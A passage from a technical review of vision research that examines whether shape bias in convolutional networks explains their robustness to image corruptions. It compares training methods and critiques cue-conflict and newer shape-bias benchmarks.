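Gavrikov and Keuper kept the network design fixed and compared 48 training methods, including augmentations, stylized training and adversarial training (training on images altered to mislead the network). Under the strongest adversarial training, shape bias reached 72%, but accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 28.8%, from 40.9% without an adversary. Among the other networks, shape bias did not correlate significantly with a robustness score that combined ImageNet-C and two other test sets. Gavrikov and Keuper read this as support for Mummadi and colleagues' view that shape bias does not cause robustness to corruptions. They argue that a bias worth training for should rise steadily with every kind of generalization, whereas shape bias shows many exceptions and opposite trends in different groups. This standard is stricter than causation requires, because variation in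 other influences can hide a real cause. Gavrikov and Keuper concede that the results from their adversarially trained networks can neither prove nor rule out a causal link.

Their figures for individual networks are more informative than the overall correlation:

| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on stylized images (16 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
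| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 37.1% |
| AugMix | 30% | 77.5% | 50.8% | 45.5% |
| DeepAugment | 39% | 76.7% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion-style noise | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 47.1% |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 23% | 77.4% | 51.9% | 45.0% |
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 17% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 38.4% |
| Stylized images, texture labels | 20% | 75.3% | 41.8% | 35.5% |
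| Stylized images, shape labels | 28% | 76.2% | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Stylized images, mixed labels | 26% | 76.9% | 48.3% | 56.0% |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised shape bias, and their combination raised it most. Shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 across the baseline and the 12 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper class as augmentation-trained.

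Several networks do not fit the pattern of higher shape bias going with higher accuracy on corrupted images. The noise-trained network has almost the same shape bias as the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, but it is 15 points less accurate on corrupted images. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of this gap, since it keeps 66% of that accuracy under corruption while the other network keeps 79%. PixMix, which blends training images with pictures such as fractals, raised accuracy on corrupted images by almost 11 points but shape bias by only 2 points.

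The newer training recipe from the PyTorch software library is the clearest exception. It raised corruption accuracy by about 9 points while shape bias fell by 4, so robustness can evidently improve a good deal without more reliance on shape. Accuracy on stylized images hardly changed, so a better ability to use shape when texture is unreliable does not explain the gain either. Higher clean accuracy accounts for some of it, but the network also keeps 62% of its clean accuracy under corruption, compared with 54% after ordinary training.

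The last three rows are the most relevant to stylized training itself. They cover the ResNet-50s that Li and colleagues trained on stylized images with different labels, and they provide the comparison missing from their paper. Stylized images raised corruption accuracy by 6.5 points with shape labels but by only 0.7 points with texture labels. The two networks differ by less than a point in clean accuracy, which is far too little to explain the gap.

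Shape bias rose only when the labels were based on shape. This fits the shape explanation and counts against the simplest augmentation explanation, in which the labels should not matter. But texture labels also work against the usual effect of augmentation, so an augmentation explanation that takes labels into account would predict the same result.

The size of the changes is harder to reconcile with the shape explanation. Shape labels added 7 points of shape bias and 6.5 points of corruption accuracy, whereas noise training added 30 points of shape bias and only 3.3 points of corruption accuracy. Higher accuracy on stylized images, which could be the better measure of shape use, did not always come with higher corruption accuracy. Shape labels raised accuracy on stylized images from 37.1% to 64.5%, but the mixed-label network was 8.5 points worse than the shape-labelled one on those images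 and slightly better on corrupted photographs.

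## Raising shape bias without style transfer

The best current case for the shape explanation comes from methods that make networks rely on shape without style transfer. The largest rise in shape bias came from training a ResNet-50 on images that start out blurred, grey and low in contrast and gradually become clear, as a child's vision does. One version raised shape bias from 34% to 83%. The network was also about twice as accurate as a normally trained one under severe noise, blur and weather effects. But degrading the training images is also a form of data augmentation, so, as with style transfer, the gain in accuracy could come from either shape bias or augmentation.

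A method that changes the network but not the images would better separate the effect of shape bias from that of data augmentation. Informative Dropout is such a method, and it raised average accuracy on corrupted images by less than half a percentage point. The papers on two others, activation sparsity and max-pool dilation, do not report accuracy on common corruptions.

### Edge maps laid over shuffled photographs

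The edge-map method of Tripathi and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's mCE by more than twice as much as SIN+IN training did. The method combines an edge map with a shuffled photograph, so that only the edge map shows a coherent shape, and gives the combined picture the edge map's label. The training loss weights ordinary photographs at 0.65 and combined pictures at 0.35.

The table compares ordinary training, the mixed-label stylized training of Li, Yu and colleagues, and this edge-map method. Each cell gives the results in that order.

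| Network | Shape bias (%) | Features encoding shape (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.8 / 23.1 / 23.5 | 17.0 / 18.5 / 19.5 | 75.0 / 67.5 / 58.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 22.4 / 27.7 / 26.0 | 17.8 / 20.4 / 22.2 | 69.8 / 62.2 / 53.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 / 28.8 / 27.9 | 18.0 / 20.7 / 22.8 | 67.2 / 58.9 / 53.0 |
| ViT-S | 33.3 / 36.6 / 34.6 | 21.4 / 21.6 / 22.1 | 55.1 / 42.2 / 41.5 |

Shape bias on cue-conflict images does not predict which method is more robust. Mixed labels gave the higher shape bias in three of the four networks, but edge maps gave the better mCE in all four. Tripathi and colleagues put more trust in the measure in the middle column, which comes from Islam and colleagues. It uses pairs of images with the same shape to estimate how many of a network's features encode shape. Edge maps score higher on it in all four networks. The measure uses stylized images, so it is unlikely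 to favour edge maps unfairly.

In the three ResNets, edge maps raised the share of shape features about 1.7 times as much as mixed labels did, and they lowered mCE about twice as much. This is some of the better evidence for the shape explanation, but the pattern does not hold in ViT-S, where mixed labels hardly changed the share of shape features but lowered mCE by 12.9 points.

Shape recognition improved less on other tests. ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes stayed at 54.4%, although ResNet-101's rose from 49.4% to 61.3%. Tripathi and colleagues also trained a small network on each ResNet's frozen features to separate objects from background. The score for ResNet-50 fell slightly, from 79.8 to 79.2, even though its mCE had dropped the most.

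The gain may come partly from the way the method recombines images. The method resembles Mixup, which lowered mCE by 8 points in Qiu and colleagues' tests without any edge maps. The overlaid edges also add fine, irregular lines to every combined picture, much as noise augmentation adds grain. Tripathi and colleagues report no experiment that removes the edge maps, the shuffling or the random weights one at a time. A closer control would keep the same pictures but label them by the shuffled photograph. If the model remained as robust, that would be strong evidence against the shape explanation.

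### Matching blurred copies and grouping classes

Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, added terms to the training loss without changing the labels. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 19 corruptions.

Their frequency method rests on the idea that texture is mostly fine detail and shape is mostly coarse. Each of the first three convolutional layers processes its input *x* and a filtered copy *x′* that keeps mainly the low frequencies. The added loss penalizes differences between the two sets of responses:

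$$L=L_{\text{class}}+0.2\sum_{\text{3 layers}}\text{MSE}\big(\text{Conv}(x),\text{Conv}(x')\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the filter responses to the original and to the copy. If a filter responds with 3 to the original and 1 to the copy at some position, the squared difference there is 4. The network can lower this penalty by using filters that respond to coarse structure.

The contrastive method instead trains the network to represent images from the same class similarly and images from different classes differently. Ranabhat and colleagues expected this to favour shape because cats, for example, vary more in colour and fur than in shape.

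| Training | Clean accuracy | All corruptions | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 70.9% |
| Frequency method | 84.2% | 68.6% | 49.6% | 72.8% |
| Contrastive method | 86.2% | 69.1% | 51.1% | 71.7% |

These gains are tiny, and neither is good evidence that shape bias improves robustness. The contrastive network improved more on clean images than on corrupted ones, so better classification in general is enough to explain its result. The frequency network improved on all five blurs, but its average accuracy on the other 14 corruptions fell from 67.4% to 67.1%. The filtered copies it trained on are in effect blurred images, as Ranabhat and colleagues acknowledge, so it improved on the kind of corruption it was trained on. They did not compare it with a network trained only on blurred images.

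They also did not measure shape bias, leaving that to future work. They concede that the contrastive network may have learned to use backgrounds or other incidental features of a class. The title's claim about promoting shape bias is therefore still a hypothesis.

### A training sequence modelled on infant vision

The strongest results come from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They combined decades of measurements of human eyesight, from birth to age 25, into a schedule for degrading training images. The schedule covers three aspects of vision:

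- Acuity: the images start out blurred and become sharper.
- Colour: they start out grey, and the colour gradually returns.
- Contrast sensitivity: at first they lack their weaker wave patterns, which gradually return.

The contrast step splits an image into its wave patterns and deletes any whose power is below a threshold. At a simulated age of *t* months, the threshold is

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

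Here *P*ₘₐₓ is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and *C*ₜ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings β and λ control how much detail is missing at birth and how fast it returns. With β = 0.0001, the threshold for a newborn with *C* = 0 is one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power, and all weaker patterns are lost. If *C* were 0.8 at month 60 and λ were 150, the threshold would be one fifty-thousandth, and at *C* = 1 no patterns would be lost.

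Lu and colleagues chose three versions of the schedule, which differ mainly in how long the images stay degraded. They trained ResNet-50 with each version on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, and tested every network on undegraded images. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest schedule raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. The balanced schedule raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and the strongest raised shape bias to 90%. These shape biases are medians over 16 categories, so they are not exactly comparable with those calculated from all images together.

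The robustness test used 16 corruptions at five severities, a set that overlaps with ImageNet-C but also includes rain and missing pixels. At high severities, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate under pixelation, compression and similar damage. The balanced network was less accurate on clean images, so better classification overall cannot explain the gain. Robustness mostly rose with shape bias from the mildest schedule to the strongest.

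Lu and colleagues infer that the networks are robust because they use shape-based features. But a stronger schedule also involves more training on degraded images, so the augmentation explanation predicts the same ranking. Blur is the clearest overlap, since it appears in both the training sequence and the test.

#### Acuity, colour and contrast separately

Contrast sensitivity accounts for most of the effect. When only contrast sensitivity matured during training, shape bias was 73%, compared with 85% in the same experiment when acuity and colour matured too. Shape bias was 41% with acuity alone and 44% with acuity and colour. Contrast sensitivity also helped more than either other aspect alone against most corruptions. Acuity and colour helped with motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression but did little against noise or weather.

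The ingredient that raised shape bias most also raised robustness most, as the shape explanation predicts. Lu and colleagues argue that strong low-frequency patterns carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly uniform texture.

However, deleting weak patterns could also protect against noise more directly. A network trained on images without weak patterns is less likely to rely on them, and noise consists largely of weak patterns spread over many frequencies. The ablation may also understate the value of blur and colour loss. The standard augmentations for all the networks, including the ordinary one, already included random blurring and greyscale conversion, so deleting weak patterns was the only wholly new kind of degradation. Each ablated network comes from a single training run.

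#### The shuffled schedule

Lu and colleagues ran a control that comes close to separating shape bias from data augmentation. They applied the same acuity, contrast and colour values in random order during training, so the network saw the same range of degradations without the progression from poor to clear vision. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in chronological order had a clearly higher shape bias than the shuffled one, averaged over three runs.

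Comparing the chronological and shuffled networks holds the augmentation roughly constant while shape bias changes. But Lu and colleagues report only shape bias, not accuracy on corrupted images. If the chronological network were also more robust, that would strongly support the shape explanation. If the two were equally robust, the robustness would more likely come from training on degraded images. The order could also matter for other reasons, since the shuffled network is still trained on heavily degraded images late in training and may retain more of what it learned from them.

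*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applies a similar approach to networks that learn from unlabelled videos. It combines colour and acuity schedules with scenes that change smoothly over time, and reports that the combination and each part alone improve robustness to corruptions. This suggests that the benefit is not specific to one training method, but it does not show whether the benefit comes from shape bias or data augmentation.

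### Informative Dropout

In *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce texture bias without altering the training images. Ordinary dropout switches off a network's responses at random during training. Informative Dropout is more likely to switch off a response if the image patch that produced it looks like its surroundings, as patches of fur or plain sky do. It usually keeps responses to edges and corners, which look less like their surroundings.

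The method scores each patch by its self-information, *I* = −log *q*, where *q* is an estimate of how probable the patch is given its neighbours. The chance of dropping the response is then proportional to

$$e^{-I/T}$$

At a temperature *T* of 1, a repetitive patch with *I* = 1 is about 7 times as likely to lose its response as a distinctive one with *I* = 3. At 0.3, the value used for the corruption tests, it is almost 800 times as likely. At a very high temperature the difference vanishes, leaving ordinary dropout. Shi and colleagues then removed the dropout and trained the network a little further on the full images, so any change in behaviour had to come from the weights.

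The patch-shuffle test did find a change. On a 4 × 4 grid, an ordinary network kept 93% of its accuracy and the Informative Dropout network kept 80%. The effect on corruptions was mixed. The table averages the results for ResNet-18 on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories:

| Corruptions | Ordinary | Informative Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (4) | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Blur (4) | 70.6% | 67.5% |
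| Snow, frost and fog | 64.2% | 66.3% |
| Other (7) | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| All 18 | 70.6% | 71.0% |

Clean accuracy was practically the same, at 83.0% and 83.1%. The overall gain is too small to be strong evidence without repeated runs, and it disappears when both networks are also trained adversarially (70.3% without Informative Dropout, 70.1% with it). The paper gives the severity as level 1 in one place and level 5 in another. Accuracies this close to the clean score suggest level 1, so the results may provide little evidence about severe corruption.

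The gain on noise is more interesting than the average gain, because the network was not trained on noisy, stylized or otherwise altered images. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss on blur to the fact that blur damages shapes, while most other corruptions damage texture. This fits the shape explanation if "shape" means crisp contours.

Informative Dropout also changes more than shape bias. Dropping responses varies what the later layers receive, so it works somewhat like augmentation inside the network. It also trains the network to work without responses from flat regions, where added noise is especially disruptive. Ordinary dropout at the same rate would be the natural control, but Shi and colleagues report that comparison only for learning new classes from a few examples. On that task, ordinary dropout raised accuracy from 35.2% to 35.5%, and the best setting of Informative Dropout raised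 it to 37.9%.

Varying the temperature also produced networks with different degrees of shape reliance. Accuracy on paintings, cartoons and sketches rose with shape reliance up to a point and then fell, and that point differed among the three. Testing these networks on common corruptions would have been very useful, since they were all trained on the same images.

### Activation sparsity and max-pool dilation

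In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) increased the shape bias of trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks without further training. In each feature map, they kept only the strongest responses, for example the top 10% or 20%, and set the rest to zero. This raised the networks' shape bias to the level of leading vision transformers or above. When the researchers generated images from a network's responses, the strong responses reproduced mainly the structure of a scene and the weak ones mainly its texture.

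This would be an almost ideal test, because the network has the same weights and training history with and without the sparsity. Running both versions on ImageNet-C would be easy, but the main text has no such results, and Li, Li and colleagues use "robustness" to mean resistance to misleading textures. They also trained ResNet-18 with sparsity on two sets of 10 ImageNet classes. Accuracy on stylized images rose from 49.3% to 55.4% on one set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the other, and accuracy on clean images rose by about 2 points on each.

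A gain on corrupted images might still not come from shape bias. Setting weak responses to zero could remove those that noise triggers, which would help whether or not the network used shape. Results on snow or compression would therefore be better evidence than results on noise.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, made an even smaller change, to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a feature map. They spread out the positions in the window so that a 3 × 3 window covers a 5 × 5 area, expecting the wider view to favour overall shape. They froze the filters of a trained ResNeXt-50 and retrained only its final layer on six small datasets.

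Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on silhouettes and 1.7 on traffic signs, but fell by 0.9 on sketches, 1.6 on anime faces, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this as a shift from texture to shape, but such a shift should not have lowered accuracy on sketches. The frozen filters had learned to work with ordinary pooling, so the change may instead have damaged the network, especially on tasks that depend on fine detail. They tested neither cue-conflict images nor corruptions, so their results don't directly address the dispute.

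### Relevance to stylized training

These results make it plausible that some ways of learning shape improve robustness, but they are weak evidence that stylized training works that way. The SIN network of 2018 and the balanced network of Lu and colleagues have almost the same shape bias, 81% and 83%, yet the first is worse than an ordinary network on most kinds of blur and the second is much better. This difference is explained by their training images rather than their shape bias, since the first network trained on images full of crisp brushwork and the second on images with a lot of blur.

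The two networks may also have learned different kinds of shape. Lu and colleagues tested several networks on scenes whose elements form a hidden object, such as a teapot made of buildings. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognized the object in 9% of the images and one trained on stylized images in 14%, compared with 36% for their most shape-biased network. Stylized training probably provides much less of whatever benefit that network gets from recognizing overall form.

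Informative Dropout matches stylized training more closely. Like SIN training, it improved robustness to noise and snow and reduced robustness to blur, but it did so without changing the images. Reliance on contours could therefore explain part of the SIN network's pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It is less likely to explain the broader gains from SIN+IN training, which also improved robustness to three of the four types of blur.

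## Whether cue-conflict images measure shape bias

Most of the evidence that shape bias and robustness do not always go together uses the cue-conflict ratio. Newer tests rank several networks differently, and their results on stylized training conflict. Kim and colleagues found that SIN+IN training made a ResNet-50 clearly better at recognizing contours. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) found that stylized training did little or nothing to improve a network's ability to recognize an object from the arrangement of its parts. None of the newer studies tested the edge-trained networks of Mummadi and colleagues.

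### Training and testing on style-transferred images

Tripathi and colleagues objected that the cue-conflict ratio favours networks trained on style-transferred images. Such a network has been trained to name the object and ignore the style, so its high score could come partly from familiarity with such images.

As a precaution, Geirhos and colleagues made the test images with the older method of Gatys and colleagues instead of AdaIN. The test textures also came from photographs instead of paintings. The older method matches the correlations between feature maps to those of the style image, while AdaIN matches each map's mean and spread. But the precaution helps only to a degree, because both methods keep the main contours and cover the whole picture, including the background, with another image's patterns.

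The filled-silhouette control uses images made without style transfer, such as a cat silhouette filled with elephant skin on a white background. The 32 human observers again favoured shape. The SIN network also gave more shape answers than the IN network on these images, so familiarity with style transfer cannot explain the whole rise in shape bias.

This could still explain part of the result. Ordinary CNNs had a weaker texture bias on the filled silhouettes, which do not separate shape from texture cleanly. The silhouettes also have sharp edges against a white background, which may help a network that relies on crisp contours.

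### Faults in the test images

Cue-conflict images measure a preference between shape and texture only if both are recognizable. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both in such images, people named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. Some shapes are nearly invisible too, such as that of a keyboard covered in elephant skin.

These results cast some doubt on the human shape bias of 95.9%. Geirhos and colleagues told observers to ignore the shape and report the texture, found that they still showed a substantial shape bias, and concluded that people find shape hard to ignore. But the observers may have been unable to identify many of the textures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues point out that the observers answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may also have influenced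 their answers.

The texture cue can also contain shapes. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many copies of the object, so a "clock texture" contains the outlines of clocks. Kim and colleagues checked for this by comparing networks' accuracy on each class across different kinds of image. Accuracy on the texture cue was partly correlated with accuracy on pure shape images, which should not happen if the cue contains only texture. Accuracy on the shape cue was correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, and not on silhouettes. A "shape answer" may therefore depend more on local contours than on an object's overall form.

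Another problem is that the scoring considers only the test's own categories. If a network's top three choices are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit is not among the categories, the test counts the answer as cat. With this restriction, Kim and colleagues found shape answers on 20% of images and texture answers on 30% across a set of ImageNet-trained CNNs. When they allowed all 1,000 classes, the figures fell to 4% and 21%, so most of the shape answers had not been the networks' first choices.

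### Reliance compared with preference

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicts by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. This measures reliance, which can differ from preference. For example, a network that recognizes 95% of ordinary teapots, 90% of teapots with smoothed surfaces and 30% of teapots cut up and shuffled would rely heavily on shape. But it might still answer "camel" when a teapot has the surface of a camel, because the camel's texture fills the picture. The cue-conflict test would then record a preference for texture.

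How much a model relies on each cue seems more relevant to common corruptions than which cue it follows when shape and texture conflict. Noise and blur damage the cues in a photograph, but they don't add convincing evidence for another class, as cue-conflict images do.

Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They shuffled patches on a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and on a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained after each change. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

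| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mostly on local shape. The first claim is reasonable, since a network that needed fine texture should have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy. The comparison between shape and texture is less certain because the alterations differ in strength. By their measurements, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of its shape. A stronger filter might have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

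Shuffling also adds straight borders between patches. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew these borders on intact images. On a 4 × 4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 81% with the borders alone and 55% with full shuffling. The modern ResNet-50 scored 87% and 84%, so the borders could account for most of its drop in score. This strengthens the doubt about the patch-shuffle results for Mummadi and colleagues' edge-trained networks.

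The modern training recipe also makes a low score on shuffled images harder to treat as a good sign. By this test, the recipe made ResNet-50 less dependent on shape, yet networks trained with similar recipes recognize pure shape images much better than an ordinary ResNet-50 does. A network that can use several cues loses less accuracy when one is removed, so it can score well on shuffled images and still be good at recognizing shape.

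### A benchmark with separate shape and texture images

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the cue-conflict test with REFINED-BIAS, which has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten of the categories, such as hourglass, are easy to recognize by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, by texture. Each image contains only one cue. The shape images show an object's contours in white on black, and the texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside the object.

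The score depends on how highly a network ranks the correct class among all its possible answers. If *r*ᵢ is the rank of the correct class for image *i*, then over *N* shape images

$$\text{shape sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three images give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. Unlike the cue-conflict ratio, shape sensitivity cannot rise just because a network has become worse at recognizing texture.

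Kim and colleagues retested the SIN+IN network and Shape-ResNet, along with many other ResNet-50s. The table combines their results with the accuracies on corrupted images that Gavrikov and Keuper measured. The network Kim and colleagues label "V2" is presumably the one trained with the newer PyTorch recipe, since both have a clean accuracy of 80.3%.

| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Accuracy on corrupted images |
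|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 41.1% |
| SIN+IN | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| SIN+IN, fine-tuned (Shape-ResNet) | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 43.6% |
| AugMix | 32% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 50.8% |
| DeepAugment | 36% | 0.71 | 0.52 | 54.4% |
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 19% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 50.0% |
| Strong adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | – |

The adversarially trained network changes rank the most between the two measures, with the highest cue-conflict shape bias in the table and the lowest shape sensitivity. Gavrikov and Keuper had found that strong adversarial training raised shape bias but reduced accuracy on corrupted images. If such training makes a network worse at recognizing shape, this result no longer counts as evidence against the shape explanation.

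Two cases of robustness without added shape bias also become less convincing. Shape-ResNet and the PyTorch network have about the same cue-conflict shape bias as the ordinary network, or a lower one, but both recognize contours considerably better. The cue-conflict ratio may therefore have obscured a real link between using shape and being robust. This fits the cautious shape explanation, in which robustness depends on a network's ability to use shape rather than its preference for shape.

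Networks with similar shape sensitivity can still differ in accuracy on corrupted images. SIN+IN training and AugMix give nearly the same shape sensitivity, but AugMix gives 4 points more accuracy on corrupted images. DeepAugment gives slightly lower shape sensitivity than SIN+IN training but 7.5 points more accuracy. The link between shape sensitivity and accuracy could also have a common cause, since training on varied images might help a network recognize both corrupted photographs and white contours on black. This benefit would not extend to all unusual images, though, because texture sensitivity fell slightly in most of these networks.

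Kim and colleagues expected networks with stylized training to show a higher preference for shape, and they judged their benchmark partly by whether it showed this. Its results are therefore weaker independent evidence that stylized training increases shape preference. When they ran Burgert and colleagues' benchmark on the SIN+IN network, Shape-ResNet and a network from Li, Yu and colleagues, the results pointed towards texture. This may be the same effect as with the modern recipe, where a network that copes better with shuffled parts appears to rely less on shape.

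### Tests of global arrangement

Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, the chance of guessing both is 1 in 81, or about 1.2%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, while the best models came close to human scores. BagNets, which process only small patches of an image, scored 1.4% to 5.5%, so the joins between pieces are not enough to identify the objects.

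Networks trained on stylized images had much higher cue-conflict shape bias than their ordinarily trained counterparts but scored about the same on these pairs. The generated pictures imitate paintings, so familiarity with paintings should, if anything, have helped the stylized networks. Stylized training therefore probably doesn't improve corruption robustness by teaching networks to use how an object's parts are arranged overall.

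Across all 86 models, however, scores on these pairs correlated with robustness to noise at 0.81, compared with 0.62 for cue-conflict shape bias. This supports the idea that a better measure of shape use would show a stronger link with robustness. But the models also differ in design and in the amount and type of training data, which could explain much of the correlation. The highest scores came from large transformers trained with captions or without labels. Stylized training is a more controlled comparison, and it improved robustness while hardly changing the use of global arrangement.

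Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) raise the familiarity problem in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* and offer a test without stylized images. They took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and made two scrambled versions of each that kept its local patterns but not its layout. The test uses a network's features to pick the odd one out of the three images, and the correct answer is the original. The SIN network scored 52.6%, below the ordinary ResNet-50's 69.4%. Humans scored 85.5%, and guessing would give 33%.

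Wen and colleagues conclude that the SIN network's high cue-conflict score does not come from a better representation of global structure. The result fits that conclusion, but the network's low score on this test could partly reflect its insensitivity to texture. The original stands out only if the network represents the two scrambled versions as similar. They share textures but have different layouts, so a network that was insensitive to texture and highly sensitive to layout might represent all three images as equally different. The anagram pairs are better evidence because they do not have this problem.

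### Consequences for the edge-map experiment

The measurement problems both strengthen and weaken Mummadi and colleagues' argument. If familiarity inflated the SIN network's score, the edge-trained network's advantage in using shape would be larger than it appeared, and its lack of robustness would be stronger evidence against the shape explanation. The objection that SIN has the higher shape-bias ratio would also be weaker.

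However, cue-conflict images seem to measure mainly sensitivity to local contours, which a network can learn from edge maps. The edge-trained network could therefore have scored well without learning much about global shape. If so, its failure on corrupted photographs would show that sensitivity to contours is not enough for robustness, but would not test the role of global shape.

REFINED-BIAS would not settle this, because its shape images are line drawings, which would favor edge-trained networks by resembling their training images. The anagram pairs would be a fairer test because they involve neither edge maps nor style transfer. Doshi and colleagues included an AlexNet trained only on edges, but their controlled comparisons cover stylized training, adversarial training and activation sparsity, not edge maps. Running the anagram test on Mummadi and colleagues' IN, SIN and E networks would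 show whether training on edge maps led to any use of global shape. If the E network scored well above the other two, that result combined with its poor robustness would be much stronger evidence against the shape explanation than the cue-conflict counts are.
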